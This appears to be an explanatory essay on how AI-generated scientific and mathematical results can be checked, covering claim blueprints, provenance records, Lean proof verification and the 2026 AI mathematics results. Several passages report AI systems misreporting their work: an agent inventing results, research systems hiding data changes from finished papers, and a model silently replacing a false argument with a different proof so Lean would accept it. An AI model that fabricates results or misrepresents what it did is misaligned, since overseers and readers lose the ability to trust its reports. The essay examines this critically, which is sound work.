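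Tao draws a practical rule from this difference. The Decoder's *Terence Tao argues AI could bring division of labor to math* quotes him as saying that the amount of automation people can profitably use is roughly proportionate to how stringent their verification is. By that rule, a mathematician with a proof assistant can hand over far more work than a biologist whose only check is another model's opinion. In both fields somebody still has to write the test cases and recognise when a checker has failed them, so even the optimists' view requires some human checkers, though fewer than the pessimists' view does.

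## The case that results can be built to be checkable

Optimists and pessimists mostly argue about who will check AI's results. A third group argues that checking takes so much work partly because of how scientists deliver results. A research paper presents its argument as a story, so anyone who wants to test it must first work out which claims depend on which evidence, something the author knew but mostly didn't write down. If authors, or the AI systems working for them, supplied this information along with the paper, people might be able to check work that they couldn't have produced.

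### Cheap papers and expensive checks

Ma (2026) develops this argument most fully in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*. Producing a plausible paper used to take a lot of time and expertise, which deterred many people who had nothing to report and provided a rough filter before any referee saw the manuscript. AI has made plausible papers much easier to produce, but not correspondingly easier to check.

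Suppose a paper takes 400 hours to produce and 20 hours to referee. The field then needs one hour of refereeing for every 20 hours of production. If AI cuts production to 10 hours and refereeing still takes 20, the field needs two hours of refereeing for every hour of production.

Mo estimates that the gap between AI output and human checking could grow between 250-fold and 30,000-fold within five years. That range shouldn't be taken as a forecast, because Mo extrapolates from the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, not the number of results they produce, and assumes that people's capacity to check stays constant.

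Ma doubts that better AI will close the gap by itself. Paper mills, which sell fake papers, can keep using unreliable models however reliable the best ones become. Ma also argues that a better generator lets one person produce many more papers, whereas someone has to run a better checker on each paper separately. This second argument is less convincing, because a program can check a thousand papers in parallel, although any checking done by people still takes a lot of their attention.

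Referees judge whether a result is new, whether it matters and whether it is valid, that is, supported by the evidence and reasoning. Ma concentrates on validity. A referee who knows the field can often form a first opinion about novelty and importance from the abstract, but to judge validity she has to find each claim, locate its evidence, work out the author's unstated assumptions and test whether all this supports the claim. Every careful reader repeats this work. If an author could save each checker three hours by spending 12 hours setting out the argument, four checkers would together save as much time as the author spent. Many papers have fewer than four checkers, but the author's extra work may still be worthwhile because referees' time is scarcer than authors'.

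Papers also leave out many details that careful reading can't recover. Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) report in *The Last Human-Written Paper* that 23 machine-learning papers fully specified only 45% of the 8,921 requirements that experts had listed for reproducing them.

### How a blueprint works

In May 2026 Ma proposed that authors publish a "blueprint" alongside each paper. A blueprint is a graph, meaning a set of points joined by links. The idea comes from leanblueprint, a tool mathematicians use to divide a long proof into small statements before they write it in Lean. Tao and his collaborators used it on a proof of the Polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, and contributors could work on one statement without keeping the whole proof in mind.

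In a blueprint, the author writes each claim as a separate point. She adds points for the evidence and assumptions and links each one to the claim it supports, with a note explaining the link if the reason isn't obvious. When several premises support a conclusion only in combination, she first joins them at a single point. She also marks each claim as a draft, as stated or as supported. A program then checks the structure for faults, such as a claim marked "supported" with nothing supporting it, or a circle of claims that support one another. A reviewer can then inspect the links leading to any claim and attach an objection. The author answers the objection or lowers the claim's status.

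As an invented example, suppose that researchers give a feed additive to half of a dairy herd for eight weeks and publish five claims.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| 1. Cows given the additive produced 20% less methane than the others. | Gas measurements |
| 2. They ate as much as the others. | Feed records |
| 3. The additive works by changing digestion, not by reducing appetite. | Claims 1 and 2 together |
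| 4. They gave as much milk as the others. | Milk records |
| 5. The additive cuts methane per litre of milk by 20%. | Claims 1 and 4 together |

A checker opens the link between the feed records and claim 2. She finds that the records give the weight of feed workers put in the troughs, not the weight the cows ate. The numbers are correct and the claim may be true, but this evidence doesn't support it. She can then follow the links to claim 3, which has also lost its support, because cows that eat less produce less methane. Claims 1, 4 and 5 don't depend on the feed records, so they are unaffected.

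In an ordinary paper, claim 2 might be half a sentence in the results, with claim 3 stated confidently in a paragraph several pages later. With the blueprint, the checker found the fault without rebuilding the rest of the argument. The program that looks for structural faults would have missed it, because claim 2 has evidence attached and the program can't evaluate whether that evidence is good.

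Researchers have proposed ways to publish claims as structured data before. Ma thinks these efforts stalled largely because authors did the extra work and got little in return, and expects AI agents to do much of that work now. This would make blueprints easier to adopt, but it also weakens part of the case for them, because an AI system that can write a plausible paper with little effort can write a plausible blueprint to go with it. Blueprints therefore won't make bad papers much harder to produce, so their value has to come from making results easier to check.

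### Records of how a result was made

A blueprint links a claim to its evidence, and a provenance record shows where that evidence came from. In the cow study, such a record would connect the 20% figure to the script that calculated it, the sensor files the script read, and any cows the researchers excluded. Mo argues that software should write these records as the work proceeds, because nobody can document afterwards what an agent did when it tried 10,000 configurations overnight. If someone corrects a data file, the software can flag every conclusion that depends on it.

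A few researchers already build their results to be checkable. *Universal distance modes from DESI BAO and Type Ia supernovae* (2026), a cosmology paper, comes with a register of its claims. Each entry points to the figures, stored numbers and code that support the claim, and to the other claims it relies on. A reader can use the register to look up which conclusions would be in doubt if a particular result were wrong.

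A checker can also build such a record for a paper that arrives without one. *FactReview* (2026) presents an automated system that marks each claim in a paper as supported, flawed, questioned or unverified. It attaches the evidence for each verdict, which may be a passage, another publication, a place in the code or the log of a test run, so that a human reviewer can check it. *Review the Code, Not the Story* (2026) proposes a similar table of claims and verdicts. In its sample, the claim that a method works on real 5G networks is marked "unsupported" because the files contain no sign that anyone tried it on one.

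These records are much less useful when they are attached to a whole page instead of a specific claim. *AI-Research Agents in the Wild* (2026), a survey of automated research systems, contains 3,547 references to exact lines in the software it examined. Only 230 of them, about 6%, appear beside the claim they support. The rest are in page-level lists, so a reader who doubts one sentence has to search the list for the relevant reference.

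The most ambitious plans for provenance concern laboratories that AI systems run. In *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science*, Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) set out a two-year roadmap sponsored by the US Department of Energy. Its premise is that verifying a candidate discovery is now harder than producing one. They want a record that links every claim to the data and tool runs that produced it. They also want laboratories to preserve the whole run, including the plan, the model and data versions, the human approvals and the outcomes of any tests. Software would check citations and reported results when authors submit a paper.

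The roadmap also calls for an agent's high-consequence actions to be subject to measurements that the agent doesn't control. This may be its most important recommendation, because an agent's log of its own work is not an independent check. If the agent misreads an instrument, its log will contain the wrong reading.

All of this is still a plan. The roadmap's two new milestones on trust are checks throughout an experiment and a shared benchmark for reproducibility, both due in the first year. The same group set 14 other milestones a year earlier. By its own provisional count, it has fully achieved none of them, and seven remain open.

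### Whether the formats help

Ma calls the benefit of blueprints a hypothesis that has not been fully tested. One way to test it would be to give some reviewers a paper alone and others the paper with its blueprint, then compare how long they take and how many errors they find. Ma suggests studies along these lines but reports no results. The closest evidence comes from tests in which AI models did the reading.

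Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested whether process records help an AI auditor find flaws in research. They ran two automated research systems on a classification task they had invented, so that it couldn't have been in any model's training data. In some runs the systems used only part of the data provided, or made up a new dataset, and didn't mention it in the finished paper. The researchers then gave an AI auditor 200 projects for each of four kinds of flaw, half of them with the flaw. They had planted some of the flaws.

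The auditor was right 51% of the time when it had only the paper, which is close to chance, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code. Having the logs and code raised the share of flawed projects it caught from 47% to 78% and lowered the share of sound projects it wrongly flagged from 44% to 30%.

That is a large improvement, but the auditor would still need close supervision. If 100 papers in 1,000 had a given flaw, an auditor with these error rates would flag 78 of them along with 270 of the 900 sound papers, so fewer than one in four flags would be correct. The experiment also doesn't show what happens when a system's logs are misleading, because when Luo and colleagues planted a flaw in the code, they changed the logs to match.

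Luo and colleagues gave the auditor more information, whereas a blueprint mainly rearranges information the author already has. Liu and colleagues designed a package that does both. It contains the claims, code, raw results and a history of failed attempts, all linked together. The raw results are in a separate folder so that a checking agent can rerun the code without seeing the numbers it is supposed to get.

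AI agents that used these packages answered 93.7% of questions about the research correctly, compared with 72.4% for agents that had the ordinary paper and any accompanying code. Much of that difference came from extra material in the packages, such as the experts' lists of reproduction requirements and the logs of failed runs. In a fairer comparison, limited to questions about published papers that the papers themselves could answer, agents with the packages scored 97% and the others 90%. This is the best evidence that the arrangement itself helps. However, these scores measure how well agents answer questions about a paper, which is a different task from finding mistakes in it.

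The gain was also modest when agents tried to reproduce results. Their weighted success rate was 64.4% with the package and 57.4% without it. With the package, they scored higher on eight of 15 papers, the same on five and lower on two. In one run, an agent that had the package invented its results. Both sets of experiments tested AI readers on machine-learning research, so they don't establish that people check faster or more accurately with such formats, or that the formats help in biology or chemistry.

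### A complete graph can still be wrong

Suppose the additive does nothing, but the methane sensor in the treated cows' barn reads 20% too low. The gas measurements would still support claim 1, the calculations would be correct and every link would pass inspection. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues ask separately whether a workflow ran correctly and whether its result matches physical reality. They consider the second question harder because, in the physical sciences, only measurement can settle it.

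The producer also chooses how to divide the argument. The cow researchers could have written a single claim, "the additive cuts methane by changing digestion", and linked it to "trial data". Or they could have left out claim 2, and the checker would have had to think of appetite unprompted. Omissions are hard to spot, as Litvak's test of AI reviewers showed. Ma concedes that an author can hide the real difficulty of an argument inside one large point, and that software can't tell whether a division is adequate. This could be a particular problem with a superhuman producer, which might divide an argument into steps that each look fine to a person when the mistake lies in how they fit together.

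Even a perfectly organised argument may need an expensive experiment to test it. Google DeepMind's essay *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes AI agents as making hypotheses abundant and fairly cheap, while refuting them remains slow and costly. In one example, Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat scarring of the liver. He chose two, and DeepMind's Co-Scientist agent chose three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of his drugs worked and two of the agent's did. Laboratory tests were still needed to show which of the agent's three suggestions was wrong.

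The essay concludes that the gap is widening in most disciplines, with the exception of mathematics and computer science, where a computer can often do the checking. Automated laboratories may help in some fields, though cells still take time to grow and lab work still limits the pace.

Google DeepMind develops the agents its essay describes, and the essay draws on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers. The essay recommends that governments pay for scientists' access to agents and for facilities to test the agents' ideas, and both would benefit the company. Its success stories therefore deserve some caution. Its admission that the agents' proposals need slow physical tests is more credible, and the Department of Energy roadmap reaches much the same conclusion.

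A blueprint may help people decide which of those tests to pay for, though it can't shorten them. Liu and colleagues propose starting with the claims that the most other claims depend on. In the cow study, repeating the methane measurements would test the basis of both conclusions. Weighing the feed left in the troughs would cost much less, but would only help settle how the additive works.

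## What a machine-checked proof certifies

The optimists' case is strongest in mathematics, where a proof assistant such as Lean can check a proof that nobody could read. But the program certifies only the theorem, and readers can easily assume that it has also certified the paper announcing the theorem. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, October 2026) showed that OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes equations and the Lean code published with it don't contain the same proof.

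### How Lean checks a proof

Leonardo de Moura launched Lean in 2013 while at Microsoft Research. According to Lean's reference manual, the project aims to combine convenient automation with the trust that comes from a small logical core, which other people can reimplement.

Take the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. A person could write it in Lean like this:

```lean
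theorem cubic (x : ℝ) (h : -1 ≤ x) : 0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 := by
  have key : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x - 1)^2 * (x + 1) := by ring
  rw [key]
  exact mul_nonneg (sq_nonneg _) (by linarith)
```

The first line, up to `:=`, is the statement, and the rest is the proof. The proof factorises the polynomial as (x − 1)²(x + 1). It then uses that a square is never negative and that x + 1 isn't negative when x is at least −1.

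Words such as `ring` and `linarith` call tactics, small programs that fill in routine steps. A tactic can contain bugs, and an AI system that writes the file can make mistakes, but neither can normally get a false theorem accepted, because the kernel checks everything they produce. *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes the kernel as a program with the minimum machinery needed to construct and check expressions in Lean's logic. In that logic, a statement is a type, and a proof is an object of that type. To check a proof, the kernel computes the object's type and tests whether that type matches the statement.

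A proof can use definitions, earlier theorems and axioms. Axioms are statements Lean accepts without proof, and Lean has three standard ones. The first makes two statements equal if each implies the other, the second lets a proof pick an element from any collection that isn't empty, and the third lets mathematicians treat equivalent objects as equal.

People who write long proofs often leave gaps to fill later and mark each one with the word `sorry`. Lean treats `sorry` as an extra axiom that proves whatever the gap requires, so the file still compiles, with a warning. According to Lean's manual, the editor can show blue check marks for a theorem even if a lemma it depends on contains a `sorry`. The command `#print axioms` reveals such gaps by listing every axiom behind a theorem, and any axiom beyond the standard three needs an explanation.

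The manual recommends further precautions when a proof might exploit a bug or tamper with the checking. It includes both unreviewed AI-generated proofs and deliberate attacks in this category. A person first writes the statement to be proved in a trusted file that the prover can't change. A tool named comparator then builds the proof in an isolated environment, replays it through one or more checkers and confirms that it proves that statement.

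One of those checkers, nanoda, is a separate program in a different programming language. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents another, which can check all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and runs 20% to 50% slower than the original. Carneiro also proved parts of the kernel correct. Separately written checkers are fairly independent, since a false proof would have to exploit a bug in each one to pass them all. But they all implement the same logic, so they would share any flaw in it.

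### What a person still has to read

A person has to read the theorem's statement and every definition it depends on, directly or indirectly, but can know that the theorem is true without reading the lemmas and definitions that appear only inside the proof.

Machine checking can save a great deal of reading. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, with no conventional paper, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. A day later, independent mathematicians announced that several checkers had accepted every step. The hypothesis itself takes only a few lines to state using Mathlib's definitions.

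Understanding AI concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs at once. But the checkers verify only that the steps prove the statement at the top of the file. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) noted that somebody also had to confirm that this statement matched the real problem, and that nobody outside the team had yet reported doing so.

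Small mistakes in a statement can go unnoticed. If the minus sign were missing from `-1 ≤ x` in the example above, Lean would still accept the same proof, but the theorem would no longer cover the numbers from −1 up to 1.

Definitions can hide larger problems. Bastounis and colleagues define n as the smallest natural number for which x₁ + x₂ = n has no solution in natural numbers. No such number exists, because x₁ = n, x₂ = 0 is always a solution. But a standard Lean function for "the smallest number in this set" returns 0 when the set is empty. A translation that uses this function sets n to 0 without warning, and Lean then accepts theorems about n even though the original definition doesn't pick out any number.

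A correct statement may also be narrower than its publicity suggests. The Lean theorems in OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the code released with the September proof, establish that for some smooth starting conditions and some smooth outside force on the fluid, no smooth solution lasts for all time. This is one of the accepted ways to settle the official prize problem, but it doesn't show that a smooth solution can break down without an outside force. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University claimed that stronger result in November.

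### From Flyspeck to machine translation

Mathematicians first turned to proof assistants for proofs that human referees couldn't settle. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which holds that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. The proof relied on long computer calculations. After years of work, the referees reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but couldn't confirm all of it. Hales responded by starting the Flyspeck project, which completed a formal proof in 2014 with two older proof assistants, HOL Light and Isabelle.

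The Liquid Tensor Experiment began in December 2020, when the Fields medallist Peter Scholze asked for help checking a theorem he had proved with Dustin Clausen. He thought it was possibly his most important theorem, but wasn't completely sure of the proof. Johan Commelin led a group of volunteers who finished the Lean version of the proof in July 2022. During the work, Commelin found a simpler replacement for one of the proof's ingredients, and Scholze came to better understand why his argument worked.

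People in both projects wrote a detailed plan in ordinary mathematical language and then turned it into code. The formal proof sometimes departed from the original, but the people who made the changes knew about them and could explain them. The work was slow. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, cites a 2005 estimate by Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk of about a week for each page of an undergraduate textbook.

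Autoformalisation, in which AI does the translating, has removed most of that delay. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra formalised and verified the Navier–Stokes result in 17 hours. The manuscript has 166 pages, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). At the 2005 rate, one person would have needed more than three years, and research papers are harder to formalise than textbooks. Because no person had to follow the argument while the AI wrote the code, nobody could notice where the code departed from the paper.

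### A true theorem with a false proof

Bastounis and colleagues use the cubic polynomial above to demonstrate the problem. They gave GPT-6 Astra this argument: x³ − x² − x + 1 equals (x − 1)(x + 1)², and both factors are nonnegative when x is at least −1, so the polynomial is too.

The factorisation is false. At x = 0 the polynomial equals 1, but (x − 1)(x + 1)² equals −1. The second step is also false, because x − 1 is negative for every x below 1. The researchers asked the model to write this argument as a Lean proof that compiles. It instead returned a valid proof based on the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). A reader who saw only that Lean had accepted the "translation" might conclude that the original argument was sound.

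In a second example, the written proof was correct, but the model left out one step and gave Lean a shorter argument. This is harmless if the reader only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but Lean never checked the omitted step.

The way people run these systems encourages such changes. The AI drafts a Lean proof, Lean rejects it, and the AI revises it until Lean accepts. Lean checks whether the code proves the theorem, but no step compares the code's reasoning with the text. If the text contains a false step, a faithful translation of it can't compile, so the system can succeed only by departing from the text, and the accepted proof then doesn't reveal the error.

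### Two mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof

Lemma 8.6 of OpenAI's paper concerns a function F on a torus, a surface on which each of two coordinates repeats. The lemma reverses a particular kind of differentiation and limits the size of the result and its first m derivatives in terms of F and its first m + 4 derivatives. The corresponding Lean theorem is weaker because its limit depends on F and its first m + 5 derivatives.

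The difference comes from how each proof sums an infinite series. Both split F into waves. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, a wave of frequency k has size at most about k to the power −(m + 4). Taking m derivatives of the result multiplies this by k to the power m, and reversing the differentiation can add another factor of k. This leaves a bound of about k to the power −3 for each wave, which shrinks fast enough for the sum over all waves in two dimensions to be finite. The Lean proof uses k to the power −4 instead, so it requires F to have one more derivative.

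The paper's count is therefore plausible, and the Lean proof reaches its final theorem with the weaker kind of bound. Nothing here suggests that the result is false. But Lean didn't check the four-derivative bound, so a mathematician who uses that bound can't cite the Lean proof as support for it.

The second mismatch is in an argument that two solutions of the same flow problem must be the same. The argument needs a bound on the effect of pressure near the edge of a large ball. The bound in OpenAI's paper depends only on the size of the difference between the two velocities. The Lean bound also depends on how steeply that difference varies from place to place, and rearranging terms isn't enough to derive the paper's bound from it. The paper relies on a published theorem about the operators that link pressure to velocity, whereas the Lean proof combines a more elementary fact about them with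 another inequality.

Bastounis and colleagues claim only that the Lean code can't be used to establish that OpenAI's written proof is correct, so the paper needs the same review as any other. They take no position on whether it is. Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* reports that the team found the discrepancy after two weeks of detailed checking and that OpenAI confirmed it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that OpenAI thinks its models may have produced two distinct proofs. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem.

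OpenAI's explanation is reasonable, and two proofs of a theorem are better evidence for it than one, but Lean has checked only one of them. OpenAI described the code as formalising the "results presented in" its paper. That description fits the main theorems but not Lemma 8.6, which is also a result in the paper.

A practical remedy would be to pair every lemma in a paper with a Lean theorem that has the same statement, as blueprints for formalisation projects already do. The written proof and the Lean proof of a lemma could still differ. If the statements matched, readers would know that each lemma was true and could safely reuse it. They could check the pairing without reading the Lean proofs, but they would still need to read the written proofs to learn why the lemmas hold.

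AI can help with the comparison. GPT-6 Astra found the extra derivative in under four minutes, though Bastounis and colleagues had made the task easier by telling it which lemma worried them.

Meta's attempt to formalise 26 mathematics textbooks in spring 2026 is less encouraging. The company announced 45,000 verified Lean declarations, but had relied mainly on other AI systems to check that the translations were faithful. Lean users soon found serious errors. In a discussion that Bastounis and colleagues quote, one user examined a book in which Meta claimed to have formalised 56% of the target statements, and couldn't find any that were formalised accurately. Another found that in an algebraic geometry book the system had succeeded only on material that was already in Mathlib. These comments concern individual books and give no error rate for the whole project, but they show that a large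 body of code can compile while much of it fails to express what the books state.

### What the impossibility theorem shows

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a general result, which they summarise by saying that faithful autoformalisation is "harder than any computational problem". The proof builds on the earlier example of a number that may not exist.

Suppose a textbook defines n as the smallest number for which the equation x₁ + x₂ = n has no solution, then makes a trivial remark about n. Anyone can see that no such n exists, so the remark is about nothing and a faithful translator should refuse to translate it. The researchers replace this equation with an arbitrary polynomial equation with nine or more unknowns besides n. The translator should still translate the remark if n exists and refuse if it doesn't.

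No algorithm can tell these cases apart for every equation. Work on a problem that David Hilbert posed in 1900 had already shown that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary polynomial equation has whole-number solutions. The question about n is harder still, because even a machine that could tell whether any computer program would eventually stop, which no real computer can do, would get some cases wrong or fail to answer them. The researchers produce questions at every higher level of a standard ranking of difficulty by making the definition of n more complicated. A translator that could handle them all would have to be more powerful than a machine that could answer every question at any one level.

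The theorem applies to a translator that must give either a faithful translation or a correct refusal for every possible text, so it doesn't show that ordinary translations fail. A useful translator can instead reply that it doesn't know, or ask the author to prove that n exists. Lean also has a version of "the smallest number such that" that requires this proof, so a translator that used it would make a missing proof visible. Similarly, no algorithm can determine for every program whether it stops, but people routinely prove that particular programs do.

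As far as anyone knows, the theorem also applies to human translators. A mathematician who read the same textbook couldn't be sure of settling every case, but people have still formalised a great deal of mathematics.

The theorem also doesn't explain the failures the researchers found. Any student can check the factorisation of the cubic, and the extra derivative in Lemma 8.6 has nothing to do with an undecidable definition. Those mismatches arose because the AI's goal was to make the code compile. The researchers call the design of trustworthy translators an open problem, and say a translator would have to report when it is uncertain. The theorem rules out a perfect automatic test of faithfulness for all mathematical writing, but it doesn't establish how often a careful system would make mistakes on the papers mathematicians actually write.

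### Extending the method to empirical science

Unlike a theorem about polynomials, a claim about fish or coffee needs evidence from the world. In *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* (November 2026), the Moscow chemists Medvedev, Krivoshchapov and Ostarkov propose a way to use Lean for such claims. An AI agent builds a mathematical model of a question and lists the assumptions it needs. Lean checks that the conclusion follows from them. A person then reads the assumptions and the conclusion, and either approves them or sends them back.

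They tried this on four small problems, with two AI agents working separately on each. The person usually read about 30 lines of Lean and never had to read more than 97, while the complete proofs were 115 to 428 lines long.

In the simplest problem, someone has drawn ten balls from a box of 50, all ten are black, and they want to know the chance that the next is black too. In similar boxes the average share of black balls is 75%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Both agents answered 313/384, or about 82%. That answer depends on the shape of the distribution across boxes as well as its average and spread, and both agents assumed the same standard shape. The reviewer had to see this assumption, which an ordinary written solution could easily leave out.

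In another problem, the agents had to predict when a cup of coffee would cool from 90 °C to 60 °C. Both assumed that the room was at 20 °C and that the coffee cooled at a rate proportional to the temperature difference between it and the room. The time is then the natural logarithm of 70/40, about 0.56, divided by a number that depends on the cup. One agent assumed that the mug stores no heat and got about 22 minutes. The other included the heat in the mug and got 30 to 32 minutes. Lean accepted both proofs. They don't contradict each other, because the wider ranges that the agents gave for other conditions overlap. But a person who wants to know when the coffee will reach 60 °C still has to decide which model describes the cup.

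The agents disagreed more about the number of fish in a simulated lake. They could request observations, and each built its own model. One agent's average estimate was 5,870 to 5,880 fish. The other's was about 3,388, though Lean had not certified this second figure. The first agent's estimate fell to about 2,800 if fish were easier to detect than it had assumed, and rose to about 17,000 if they were harder to detect. Medvedev and colleagues count both agents' answers as correct, but 5,870 and 3,388 can't both be close to the number of fish in the same lake.

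Lean can therefore check one part of an empirical claim, the reasoning from assumptions to conclusion. This could catch algebraic slips, unstated premises and conclusions that go further than the model allows. The chemists acknowledge that it can't establish that the assumptions are true. Readings from a faulty sensor, like the one imagined in the cow study, would enter the proof as accepted facts. The chemists also note that scientific theories usually generalise from observations, and that no amount of data proves a generalisation without an added assumption such as a probability model.

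The four problems don't show how well people would check the assumptions, which is the part left to them. To find out, someone would have to plant bad assumptions among good ones and count how many of the bad ones reviewers approved. Medvedev and colleagues expect future researchers to need both fluency in a formal language such as Lean and enough knowledge of the world to judge what a machine proposes. In the coffee problem, the reviewer would have to know that a mug holds enough heat to matter.

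## How mathematicians coped with AI results in 2026

At the start of 2026, mathematicians were testing whether AI could prove lemmas that might take a specialist a few pages. By late November they had claimed solutions to several of the field's most famous problems and to hundreds of others, but had closely read only some of the solutions.

### Three rounds of First Proof

In February a team of 11 mathematicians launched First Proof, a test made of lemmas they had proved but not yet published, so that no model could have seen the answers. *First Proof* (2026), their announcement, limits the test to the last and best-defined stage of research, when somebody has already framed the question. Anyone could post answers for a week, and mathematicians discussed them online without formally grading them.

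According to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, OpenAI's model seemed to get five of the ten problems right and Google DeepMind's agent six, though experts disagreed about one of the six. The Harvard Mathematics Department reports that the organisers found some answers "nearly impossible to vet". Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto said that the models had also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". The models cited known theorems as if these were stronger than they are, or made a crucial mistake deep in a tedious calculation. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, said that no person who knew what all the words meant would make such mistakes. Referees probably treat fluent technical language as a sign that an author understands the subject, but it was not a reliable sign in these answers.

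The organisers ran the second round themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes how they gave ten new problems to four AI systems, hid each system's identity behind an animal name and sent every answer to two or three expert referees. An answer passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system gave an answer that passed. One system solved a problem about randomly driven equations in a new way that impressed the referees, but none made substantial progress on a problem in metric geometry.

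The referees often complained that the answers gave routine steps in great detail but too little detail on the hardest ones. Some answers justified a key claim by "standard arguments", or cited papers that didn't contain it. Such proofs are slow to check because the referee has to work out the difficult part herself before she can tell whether the proof works.

Thirty referees met for two days to grade 39 answers of at most 12 pages each. If all of them attended throughout, each answer took about a day and a half of expert time. Lauren Williams, another organiser, called the grading "kind of a painful, thankless task" (Howlett, 2026, *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*).

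The third round, published on 14 October, penalized wrong answers. Referees scored each answer between −1 and 1, and an average of 0.5 or more counted as correct. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, points out that this scoring accounts for the burden of reading a wrong proof. A system could avoid the penalty by not answering. Siege, which runs on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, declined five problems and scored zero on each, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026).

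| | February | June | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest human proof | 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Systems | Open to anyone | Four | Five |
| Judges | Informal online discussion | Two or three referees per answer | Two or three referees per answer |
| Best score | About 6 of 10 | 6 or 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The problems and the scoring changed between rounds, so the scores don't measure a rate of improvement. ProofCouncil, an academic system in which models from several companies consult one another, had the best score in both June and October. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got seven in October. Even the strongest systems still gave experts some wrong proofs, on problems for which somebody already had a correct proof.

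### From one result to hundreds

In May a general-purpose OpenAI model refuted Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among N points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Bañuelos reports in *Setecientos problemas y una pregunta (II)* that nine mathematicians, including Gowers, verified the result. Will Sawin made the size of the improvement explicit on the day of the announcement, and others soon found a better figure. The usual process worked well in this case, with one important result and nine experts willing to check it.

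OpenAI followed in August with ten results. According to its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, people prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then wrote a Lean certificate for each. The certificates didn't settle every complaint, as the title of Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* shows. Lean can check a theorem but not whether its author has credited earlier work.

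The Navier–Stokes announcement came on 8 September. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports OpenAI's account that it started its model on the Millennium Prize problems, seven problems with a million-dollar reward each, only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one. Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on Navier–Stokes with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge, suggested that OpenAI's model might have drawn on his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies. Whoever is right, neither company had much reason to delay publication until the proof was easy to read. Nearly two months later, according to Hindustan Times, mathematicians were still trying to follow the argument. They also had more to do because the Lean code turned out to contain a different proof.

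On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in 372 families, each of which can contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. The company had posed about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model, which used an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing for each result. OpenAI had consulted a new advisory group of mathematicians about the release, but the group did not endorse the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

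Reports differ on how much of the release Lean had checked. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) put it at 127 of the 372 solved problems, or 34%. Later reports put it at about 42% of the main results, or roughly 300. Since 300 is about 42% of the 722 manuscripts, the later reports were probably counting manuscripts rather than problems. On either count, more than half of the release depended on human readers.

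### Reading the manuscripts

Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even reading the abstracts overwhelming, as they filled a document of about 40 pages. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a number theorist and a leading Lean advocate, looked at 30 manuscripts in his area. He told *New Scientist* that only seven seemed significant to him and only one had a formal verification, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). His count suggests that a specialist might be able to set aside most of the papers as unimportant before checking whether they are right, though it is one person's judgement of one field.

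Many readers complained about the writing. In an article that ACS (2026) republished, Melissa Lee of Monash University describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin". Infobae reports that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of the texts if a stranger had emailed them to him. But Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, thought the papers he looked at did better at citing other people's work.

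Some mathematicians were thrilled. One manuscript claims that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros where the real part is greater than 7/8. Proving the full Riemann hypothesis would lower that figure to 1/2, and earlier methods had never ruled out zeros in a whole strip of this kind. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers wrote that a person who did this would win "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked". Michael Douglas of Harvard spoke of a new era for mathematics.

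The enthusiasts and the critics were mostly judging different things. Kontorovich was talking about how much the result would matter, and Bauerschmidt about how badly some of the papers were written. A paper can be both important and badly written, which is the worst combination for checking because specialists can't ignore a paper that they also struggle to read.

Referees and other readers who got stuck also had nobody to ask. Bañuelos reports Tao's observation that a person who publishes a result takes responsibility for it, gives talks and helps others understand it. The people who released these papers didn't understand them well enough to do that.

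### What seventeen corrections mean

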